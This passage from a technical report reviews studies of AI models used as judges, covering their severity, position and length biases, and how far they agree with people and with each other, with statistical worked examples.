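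### Severity can depend on quality

A judge's severity may vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's judges gave the weakest fifth an average of 62 points more than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Some of this is a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. The top fifth includes some essays that the human grader happened to overrate, and almost any second grader would score those lower.

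The English essays allow a fairer check because two people graded each one independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The compression remained clear in two of the four essay sets, was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth. Where the compression is real, a judge gives bad work relatively high scores and good work relatively low ones. Its average severity then depends on which artifacts it scores, so a correction based on mediocre reports may be wrong for excellent ones.

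### A null result about ranking judges

Sunkavalli also asked whether severity changes a leaderboard that ranks judges by their agreement with human scores (measured by quadratic-weighted kappa), and found no convincing evidence that it does. The leaderboard doesn't rank AI systems, so this finding isn't evidence that their ranking stays the same when the judge changes.

The test estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places. The largest reversal was 0.029 in kappa, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Correcting for severity therefore had no demonstrable effect on which judge looked best, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.11. Students wrote the essays, so there were no competing AI systems to rank.

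### When the order holds and the conclusions change

Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, compared how two judges ranked the same AI systems. Their benchmark measures how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends, partners or substitutes for other people. Eight chatbots took part in 800 conversations. A model played the users, who became increasingly attached to the chatbot except in the control conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 then separately scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

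The two judges, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but their scores differed. On this scale, higher scores are worse. Sonnet 4's average score for the worst chatbot was 7.1 times its average for the best, compared with 2.4 times for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was also the harsher judge. Sonnet 4 gave 52.4% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 8.9% a 0 and mostly chose 1 instead.

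Most of the fall in the ratio would occur even if the two judges agreed on the differences between the chatbots. Sonnet 4's lowest and highest averages were 0.139 and 0.987. GPT-5.2's scores were about 0.66 higher on average, and adding that to both figures gives 0.80 and 1.65. The difference between the chatbots is still 0.85, but the ratio is only 2.1. "Seven times worse" therefore depends mainly on where the bottom of a judge's scale lies. Ratios of judge scores are best avoided unless zero has an agreed meaning.

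Singh and colleagues tested whether each of three kinds of pressure raised each chatbot's matching score, which makes 24 comparisons. With Sonnet 4 as the judge, 22 showed a statistically significant increase, compared with 12 under GPT-5.2. In seven comparisons, the score rose under one judge and fell under the other. A constant offset between the judges can't explain these differences, because it would cancel when the control score is subtracted.

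Singh and colleagues trace this to the bottom of the scale. Suppose a chatbot keeps a firm boundary in the control conversation and gives a neutral reply under pressure. A judge that scores these 0 and 1 finds an increase of one point, while a judge that scores both as 1 finds none. GPT-5.2 distinguished less between the best-behaved replies than Sonnet 4 did (lower resolution, in the terms of the version-shift formula). This affected the Claude models most, because they already had the lowest scores. All three of their effects were positive or mixed under Sonnet 4 and negative under GPT-5.2. Chance can push a real effect below zero once it has shrunk to almost nothing, but GPT-5.2 may also have weighed some replies differently.

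The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, but they agreed much less about conversations from the same chatbot. Their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but within a single chatbot's conversations the correlation averaged 0.47 and fell as low as 0.17. Large differences between chatbots had raised the overall figure, but each test of pressure compared conversations from the same chatbot, where the judges agreed less. Without human ratings, Singh and colleagues cannot tell which judge was closer to the truth, so they treat the ranking as their solid result and the effect sizes as specific to Sonnet 4.

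### Judges that widen the gaps

Changing the judge can also make systems look further apart than people think they are. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) examined this with models that are now old. Forty of its 48 judges came from prompting ten general language models in four ways each. The other eight were *reward models*, which developers train to output a single quality score. The judges ranked 63 systems on 500 difficult requests, and the study compared the results with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

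Some judges were *decisive*, meaning they exaggerated people's preferences between systems. When people preferred one system's answers to another's about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer them more than 90% of the time. This makes the better system look more dominant but doesn't change the order of the systems.

A judge can be decisive without being overconfident. Suppose system A is better than system B on average, but the measured difference between their answers varies from request to request, following a normal distribution. A's win rate is 80% if the average difference is 0.84 standard deviations, and 90% if it is 1.28. With the same average difference, cutting the standard deviation by about a third therefore raises the win rate from 80% to 90%. One model applying the same taste every time could plausibly vary less than thousands of voters with different tastes. It could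 also increase the average difference by consistently rewarding something that people care about less, such as length. The win rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The judge model's size made little difference to the ranking. With the best prompt and averaging method for each model, Llama 3.1 405B reached a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the human ranking and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.78. Choosing the best setup afterwards raises every judge's tau, and 63 systems of very different quality are easier to rank than a few close rivals. How Gera and colleagues asked for the verdict mattered nearly as much as which language model gave it. Asking for a score or a verbal grade generally produced better rankings than asking for a comparison with a fixed reference answer, so if a rescore changes both the prompt and the model, the difference can't be attributed to the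 model's strength.

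## Whether stronger judges are more accurate and less biased

Comparing the accuracy of two judges requires an independent label, such as a known correct answer, a deliberately planted error, or a human preference. Experiments with such labels show that very small judges are often much less accurate than larger ones. Among larger judges, the benefit of a stronger judge depends on the work being judged and the kind of mistake.

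### Accuracy along two upgrade paths

Yang and colleagues tested single judges along two upgrade paths an evaluator might follow. One path was four sizes of Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They used two models from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, as references.

The judges chose between two answers on LLMBar, PandaLM and a sample of 1,997 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They also graded 200 technical answers on a three-level scale. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the label.

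| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

No judge led on every dataset, and on two of them the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest. Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next one in its series, correcting for the 18 tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, and only on LLMBar (from 46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

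These tests could miss a gain that builds up over several increases in model size. Qwen3 gained another 6.1 points on LLMBar between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The results support the conclusion that the 1.7-billion-parameter model is too weak more strongly than the conclusion that size stops mattering at 4 billion.

Noisy labels can also make it hard to tell how strong a judge is. On the technical answers, the best judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.620, while people reached only 0.562 with one another, so an even better judge could not have scored much higher. There was more room for improvement on PandaLM, where the best judge reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920.

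### When the judge has a reference answer

Han and colleagues had 54 judges compare technical answers with a reference. Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. Among Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the correlation with human scores fell with each release, from 0.880 for Llama 3 to 0.868 for 3.1 and 0.860 for 3.3. Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.802, about the same as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 0.800. GPT-4.1 reached 0.862, well above the newer chat version of GPT-5.

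One possible reason is that this task needs careful reading more than expertise. A capable judge may accept a correct answer that doesn't match the reference, and so agree less with people who followed the reference strictly. Judges might also do better on answers from their own model family. The answers came from Llama 3.1 models, an Nvidia model based on them, and Mixtral 8x22B, and the two judges with the highest correlations were Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. But Gemma 3 27B, from neither family, did just as well as Mixtral, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

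### Position bias

Yang and colleagues tested for *position bias* on LLMBar by reversing the order of the answers. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts. The MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest, M2.7, changed the most.

Across the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, accuracy and the share of changed verdicts had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this is arithmetic. If the judge must pick a winner and its choice changes with the order, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Let $c$ be the share of pairs it gets right in both orders and $f$ the share on which it changes its verdict. Its average accuracy is then

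$$a = c + \frac{f}{2} \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

A judge that changes 32% of its verdicts can't be right more than 84% of the time, so accurate judges must be fairly consistent. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, one that always picked the longer answer would never change a verdict, even when the shorter answer was better.

The difference in quality between the two answers matters at least as much as the judge's strength. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare answers to 650 questions. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows how often reversing the order of the two answers produced an inconsistent verdict.

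| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Stronger judges were generally more consistent across the two answer orders, but Qwen3-4B was more consistent than Qwen3-30B on both sets. All 13 judges became less consistent on the hard pairs. Some of this inconsistency is harmless, because either choice is reasonable when two answers are equally good, and a change from a win to a tie also counts as inconsistent. The human figures aren't a strict benchmark, because different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people.

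Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When a judge first wrote a rubric for the question and used it for every pair, inconsistency fell by only about 16%.

### Length and other surface features

*Length bias* (or verbosity bias) is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Yang and colleagues measured it by adding a fixed string of harmless padding to answers. The bias score fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

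*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller judges from the same model families. GPT-4o wrote pairs of short explanations, one correct and one with a single planted error. Some versions padded the flawed explanation to about twice its length. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct explanation both with and without padding in 84.7% of cases, compared with 69.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 70.6% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 66.4%, while GPT-4o did so in 20.4% and GPT-4o mini in 10.6%.

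The larger model did better in all three families, but a judge that would miss the error even without padding also fails this test. The scores therefore reflect both accuracy and resistance to length bias. They also all look worse than they would on ordinary pairs, because the subset consists of pairs on which at least one of the tested judges had made a mistake.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found no consistent advantage for larger judges. Eleven judge models from 2024 or earlier chose the safer of two chatbot answers in 2,303 pairs that people had also labelled. The larger models generally agreed with people more often. The study then changed features unrelated to safety, such as the order of the answers or an apology at the start of an otherwise unchanged answer.

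The table shows how far each change moved one chatbot's win rate over another, in percentage points. Positive figures mean a shift towards the apologetic answer in the apology columns and towards the first answer in the order columns.

| Larger and smaller judge | Apology, larger | Apology, smaller | Order, larger | Order, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | +6 | +12 | +18 | +4 |
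| Command R Plus and Command R | +1 | −8 | +13 | 0 |
| Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x7B | +1 | +5 | −12 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | +4 | +10 | −16 | −29 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | +13 | +12 | −15 | −23 |

Apologies affected the larger model less in four of the five families, but the order of the answers affected it more in three. The small models' advantage on order may be partly due to measuring it by win rate, which doesn't change if half the changed verdicts favour the first answer and half the second. Command R's figure was zero, yet it favoured the second answer by 36 points when the two answers were identical.

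When two answers differed only in that one included an apology, GPT-4 Turbo, one of the most popular judges at the time, favoured the apologetic answer by 97 points, more than any other judge did. All these judges are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they are a clear reason not to assume that a generally capable model is an unbiased judge.

Length mattered surprisingly little. When Command R rewrote answers to be longer without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. Longer answers usually contain more information, so some of the length bias in earlier studies may have been a reasonable preference for content. (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work at Cohere, which makes both Command R models, and Command R Plus came out as the most robust judge.)

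The best of the three juries tested consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Sonnet favoured the second answer about as much as Llama favoured the first. It was more robust than a jury of all the larger models, although apologies and answer order still affected its judgments. This is a good reason to choose panel members by their measured biases as well as their strength.

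### Preference for a judge's own output

*Self-preference* is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may actually be better. Suppose a strong judge prefers its own answers to a rival's 70% of the time and people prefer them 65% of the time, an excess of 5 points. If a weak judge prefers its own answers 45% of the time and people prefer them 35% of the time, the excess is 10 points. The strong judge is then less biased, even though it chooses its own answers more often.

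A stronger judge might be less biased toward its own wrong answers. A model that misunderstands a question when answering it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and a stronger model makes fewer such mistakes. But a judge can also prefer its own answers because their phrasing or structure is familiar, and that bias may not fade as the model improves. It can also extend to related models, as Verga and colleagues found with GPT-4.

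There is little direct evidence on how self-preference changes with a judge's strength. Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had an advantage in judging explanations it had written, and it ranked sixth of seven judges. However, GPT-4o had written both explanations in each pair, so a general preference for its own style would not have favoured either one. The check makes it less likely that the benchmark favours GPT-4o, but it can't show whether GPT-4o would prefer its own work to another model's.

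### Omissions

Greater judge strength may also help with some errors but not others. Li and colleagues built a separate set of 139 difficult pairs, chosen without regard to the judges' mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 76.3%, and GPT-4o mini the least accurate, at 51.1%. For planted false facts, they scored 80.8% and 26.9%, respectively.

The judges ranked differently on the 30 pairs in which the flawed explanation left out an important qualification. Sonnet was right on 36.7% and GPT-4o mini on 51.7%. Llama 3.3 70B did best at 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 72%. Guessing would give 50%, so none of the seven judges showed a clear ability to spot omissions. There are too few pairs to conclude that weak judges spot omissions better, but judges that were strong overall evidently did not always spot them well.

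### Trained judges and newer work

Feng and colleagues found that five of six small models trained specifically to judge were more consistent on hard pairs than the models they were built from. For example, a judge built from Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 44.0% of hard pairs, compared with 57.3% for the original model. A trained judge can therefore be more reliable than its size suggests, but this advantage may depend on the tasks it was trained on.

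Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the label didn't depend on personal preference.

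Combining three base models with three training methods produced nine judges. When trained on older models' answers, all nine were less accurate on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this loss came from outdated training, since training on the stronger answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Mistakes in the stronger answers may also be harder to find. Judges trained on the stronger answers did fairly well on the older ones, where their accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on the older answers.

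An evaluator who rescores work with an old trained judge should therefore check the judge's accuracy on current work, because its published accuracy may come from answers that were easier to judge. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller for long reports by current systems.

### Research proposals and the limits of strength

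Research proposals are a harder test because they have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested 19 models on choosing between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, built from 50 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their ratings. A pair entered the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had rated them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

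These choices select for clear cases. Before the discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. The 77% comes from 85 of the final pairs. Each proposal's comparison score came from a researcher picked at random from two who had not discussed the proposal with the original rater. On 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The human advantage therefore applies to pairs with a fairly obvious winner, and experts might do little better than guessing on the rest.

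The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with an uncertainty of roughly 10 points either way. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, on average the best would score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which models judge proposals better. Fable 5 probably has some ability, because its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and rose similarly when it rated proposals one at a time. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is about 2.5 standard errors if the pairs are treated as independent, so it is better supported than the differences between models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models on general agent benchmarks, scored close to chance.

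Part of the problem was a bias in the judges, who gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question Opus 4.6 had written it to answer, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A better prompt may therefore close some of the gap, although 18 pairs is a very small sample.

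The labels also record what researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right about which project would succeed.

### When checking is easier than producing

A weak judge can sometimes check work that it couldn't have produced, because someone or something else has already done most of the difficult part. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Good tests similarly make code easier to check, and a reference answer makes it easier to check another answer.

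Judging a research proposal is different because, to decide whether an experiment would give a useful result, the judge has to predict what could go wrong, which is much of the work of designing the experiment. Omissions are also difficult to spot, because nothing in the text points to a missing control group or a study that should have been cited, so the judge has to think of these independently.

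In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models on research tasks with quick feedback. One model proposed machine-learning experiments, another ran them, and a program scored the results, which the first model used to plan its next experiment. The best human attempts took about 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 wasn't tested on TASTE, and the tasks differ in many other ways, so this isn't a direct comparison. Still, it suggests that a model can be good at choosing experiments when it sees the results, but not necessarily at judging proposals from the text alone.

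For a weak judge, the trouble is greatest with strong work, because the obvious faults have gone. Suppose a judge notices 60% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones. Report A has ten obvious faults and two subtle ones, report B has six subtle faults, and report C has one. The judge will notice 6.2 faults in A on average, but only 0.6 in B and 0.1 in C. It will easily place A last. With B and C, if it notices each fault independently, the probability that it finds nothing wrong with either is

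$$0.9^{7} \approx 0.48.$$

A stronger judge that detects 60% of the subtle faults would miss all seven only about 0.2% of the time. The weak judge can therefore do well on a benchmark full of reports like A but still fail to distinguish between the best systems. Equal scores from the weak judge are poor evidence that two strong reports are equally good.

Giving a judge source documents, tests or a reference answer can help it catch subtle errors, because it can check the work against them. This helps much less with a proposal whose main fault is that the question isn't worth studying.

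## How far judges agree on open-ended outputs

Checking a judge's accuracy requires labels, which most evaluations of reports or proposals don't have. They usually have only the panel's scores and the weak judge's scores for the same work. To interpret the difference between those scores, an evaluator needs to know how closely judges normally agree, and whether they agree less when one is stronger than the other.

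### Agreement and the size of the judges

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly. It studied plans for using software tools, which are more structured than a report and which the paper distinguishes from open-ended text. Each of the 3,808 tasks contains a user's request and a list of 8 to 19 tools. The correct plan is an ordered list of two to five calls to those tools. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions, which differ in how vague the wording is but share the same correct plan.

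Five models wrote plans and six judges scored them. Three judges are open models, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, are closed. Each judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, the structure of the tool arguments, the order of the calls, and how much of the request the plan covers. Judges scored every plan once with the correct plan as a reference and once without it.

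Without a reference, judges agreed less the more they differed in size. Across the 15 pairs of judges, the rank correlation between the gap in size tier and Cohen's kappa was −0.825. With a reference, it was only −0.171.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The list of judges doesn't include sizes for the three closed models, so their tiers can't be based on known parameter counts. The 15 pairs also come from only six judges, so one unusual judge affects five pairs. And rank correlation can be high even when the differences between pairs are small. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed least of all pairs when they had a reference, but without one they still gave the same verdict about 90% of the time, compared with an average of 92.6% for all pairs.

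Verma and colleagues publish the kappa for each pair of judges only for scoring with a reference. The table averages these kappas under two definitions of a strong judge. In the first row, the strong judges are the closed models. In the second, they are the three judges whose scores came closest to a program's scores (QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Sonnet 4.5).

| Definition of "strong" | Strong–strong | Strong–weak | Weak–weak |
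|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Measured accuracy on these plans | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The judges' general capability made no visible difference to how far they agreed, but their measured accuracy did. This is partly because two judges who both score close to the program must also score fairly close to each other, while inaccurate judges can be wrong in different ways. For example, GPT-OSS-20B was the worst of the six at scoring the choice of tools but the best at scoring the order of calls, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst.

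A seventh judge, Prometheus 2, agreed with each of the others at a rate close to chance, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.07. It is an older model trained specifically to judge text, and its scores were 20 to 30 points further from the program's than the other judges' scores were.

### A ceiling that a careless judge almost reaches

The program scores each plan from 0 to 1 on the same four criteria by comparing it with the correct plan. If the program's score is $p$ and a judge's score is $\ell$, the match is $1 - |p - \ell|$. A judge's alignment is its average match as a percentage.

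On hard requests without a reference, the judges' average alignment differed by less than two percentage points, from 77.9% for GPT-OSS-20B to 79.7% for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues describe a ceiling of 77% to 82% that more capable judges can't exceed, and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the task.

A simpler explanation for much of it is that the prompt without a reference set 1 as the default score. A judge that always gave 1 would have a match of $1 - |p - 1| = p$ on a plan that the program scored $p$, so its alignment would equal the program's average score. The table compares this hypothetical judge with the six real ones on hard requests.

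| Model that wrote the plans | Judge that always gives 1 | Six real judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

The two columns may weight the plans slightly differently, so gaps of about a point mean little. On the plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the real judges did no better than a judge that approves everything. They beat it by only 4 to 8 points on the plans by GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B, 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and at most one point for the other three.

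A jury that averaged all six judges had an alignment of 79.5% on these requests, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone. One would expect this from judges with highly correlated errors, and judges that approve nearly everything will share most of their errors.

The program is also an imperfect standard. In one task, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual. The correct plan makes two independent calculations and then combines them. A model swapped the first two calls, which makes no real difference, but the program gave the plan 0.33 for order because only the last call was in its expected place. QwQ-32B gave it 1. Some scores counted as judge errors on this benchmark therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the plan.

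### Panels that mix larger and smaller models

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison on more open-ended text. Its benchmark has 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. In one, a user asks how to remove a metal fitting from a ceiling. Each question has a checklist of one to five criteria, and a judge decides whether the answer meets, partly meets or misses each one. The answer's score is the average across its criteria.

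Two large models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each scored the same 250 answers. The two large models' scores correlated at 0.90, as did the two small models' scores. The four pairs of one large and one small model correlated at 0.86, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.90. With 250 answers, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% interval of about 0.03 either way, so mixing strengths lowered agreement slightly at most. Sharing a developer didn't raise agreement, since GPT-5-mini agreed more closely with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.90) than with GPT-5 (0.87).

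Krippendorff's alpha for all four judges was 0.867, only slightly below their average correlation of 0.89, so they must have been about equally severe.

In *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026), a model predicts how an autobiography's author behaved in a situation from a part of the book the model was not shown. The judge sees the real passage and gives the prediction a single grade, from 1 for a refusal or an answer that is off the mark to 5 for predicting the specific outcome. The five main judges range widely in capability: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the 2024 model GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4.

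All ten pairs of judges had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.93, so even the least similar pair agreed well on order. Alpha was much lower, at 0.659. Judges who differ in severity would produce such a gap. But Gulaya interprets the correlations as agreement about the ranking of experimental conditions. If they compare averages over many answers, they would be higher than correlations for single answers even if the judges were equally severe.

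Whether the panel's low alpha reaches 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, depends on how the software weights missing scores. A second program calculated 0.668 from the same scores, so passing or failing a fixed threshold can mean little.

Adding two more judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowered alpha to 0.535. Both gave scores about one point higher than the others. Adding them also lowered the smallest pairwise correlation to 0.29, which a uniform increase in scores can't do by itself. Gulaya also mentions that the Gemini judges scored only part of the material. The top of the scale probably contributed too, because a judge that adds a point has to give a 5 to work that others would separate into 4 and 5.

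Gulaya left the Gemini judges out of the main panel, partly because of how they scored test answers of known quality. One of these was the correct passage followed by irrelevant padding. The three Claude models gave it an average of 5.00, GPT-5.4 gave it 4.80, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.80, GPT-4o 3.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.20. The small Haiku model scored the padded answer the same as Opus did, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was much further from the other judges than the smaller Flash was. The Gemini judges were harsh on this test but lenient on the real answers, so artificial test answers may not show how severely a judge will score real ones.

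Excluding judges can inflate a panel's agreement, even when there are good reasons to exclude them. The alpha of 0.659 covers only the five judges that remained after the two most divergent were removed, and a new judge chosen at random might not agree with the others as closely.

### A panel of strong judges

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement in the literature. It tests 23 models on 74 questions from examinations for Brazilian judges, including exercises that require writing a complete civil or criminal judgment. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 scored every answer from 0 to 10 using the examiners' official marking guide. Their four rankings of the models had a Kendall's W of 0.984, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.98.

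Strong judges can give the same model different scores. The best model averaged 6.45 under GPT-5.1 and 7.43 under Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of 0.98 points. The gap was 1.21 points for the second-ranked model and 0.33 for the sixth. With a pass mark of 6, three models would pass under GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, and five would pass under either Gemini judge. All four judges are strong, so if a weak judge passed two more systems than a strong one, an evaluator couldn't conclude that its weakness was the cause.

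Close agreement between judges also doesn't make the ranking certain, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The 95% intervals of the top five models overlap, so next year's examination could rank these models differently even if four judges agree on their current order.

### The results side by side

The table shows these figures next to the agreement results from earlier in the report. "Mixed" means the judges differ clearly in size or general capability.

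| Study | Artifact | Judges | Unit compared | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pires and colleagues | Legal answers and judgments | Four strong | System | Kendall's W | 0.98 |
| *ReFigBench* | Rebuilt figures | Two, mixed | System | Spearman | 0.99 |
| *CoMPASS* | Chatbot conversations | Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 | System | Spearman | 0.98 |
| *CoMPASS* | Same | Same | Conversation | Spearman | 0.80 |
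| *CoMPASS* | Same | Same | Conversation, within one chatbot | Spearman, average | 0.47 |
| *EnterpriseClawBench* | Office work, text | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Single output | Spearman | 0.92 |
| *EnterpriseClawBench* | Office work, visual | Same | Single output | Spearman | 0.87 |
| Choi and colleagues | Answers about images | Four, mixed | Single answer | Alpha | 0.87 |
| Gulaya | Predictions of behaviour | Five, mixed | Single answer | Alpha | 0.66 |
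| Gulaya | Same | Seven, mixed | Single answer | Alpha | 0.54 |
| *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* | Generated images | Two small | Single image | Weighted kappa | 0.69 |
| Verma and colleagues, no reference | Tool plans | Six, mixed | Single criterion | Kappa, average | 0.56 |
| Verma and colleagues, with reference | Same | Same | Single criterion | Kappa, average | 0.42 |

The agreement values range from 0.42 to 0.99, and judge strength explains little of that variation. The mixed pair in *ReFigBench* agreed as closely as the four strong judges in *Magis-Bench*. The unit compared predicts agreement much better, as the three *CoMPASS* rows show within a single set of scores. Because the statistics also differ, the table can't be used to rank the panels by quality.

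### Systems and single artifacts

We can infer little about single answers from the *Magis-Bench* ranking, because averaging removes most of a judge's random error. Suppose the 23 systems have true averages with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, answers from the same system vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each judge adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Two judges' scores would correlate at about 0.51 on single answers, but at about 0.97 on system averages over 74 questions. Judges could therefore often differ by two or three points on a single answer and still reach a W of 0.984. That W is very little evidence about whether a weak judge could replace the panel for deciding if a particular report is good enough.

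### The spread of quality

Choi and colleagues took 50 of their 250 answers from each fifth of the score range, so that bad, middling and excellent answers were equally common. This is a sensible way to test a judge across its whole scale, but it gives a higher correlation than a purely random sample would.

Suppose the true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29, and two judges correlate at 0.88. If their errors are independent and equally large, each judge's error has a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the artifacts were closer in quality, the same errors would produce a lower correlation.

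| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation between the judges |
|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 |

An evaluator who rescores only the reports by the five best systems should therefore expect lower agreement than in a published study that includes weak systems. To check whether the weak judge is the cause, the evaluator can compare its agreement with the panel to the agreement between two panel members on the same reports.

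Often a study needs judges to agree only about the difference between conditions. For example, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' political stance moves when a question uses terms from one side of a debate, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Answers to opposing versions of a question were 0.74 points apart on average on a five-point scale. A judge that placed every answer half a point too far to one side would still find that difference.

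Judges agree less often on the direction of smaller changes. In Gulaya's data, the judges agreed 93% of the time when the panel's average change was between 0.25 and 0.5 points, but only 74% of the time when it was between 0.1 and 0.25. It is therefore fairly common for a panel to score one prompt 0.15 points above another and for the weak judge to rank them the other way.

### One grade or several criteria

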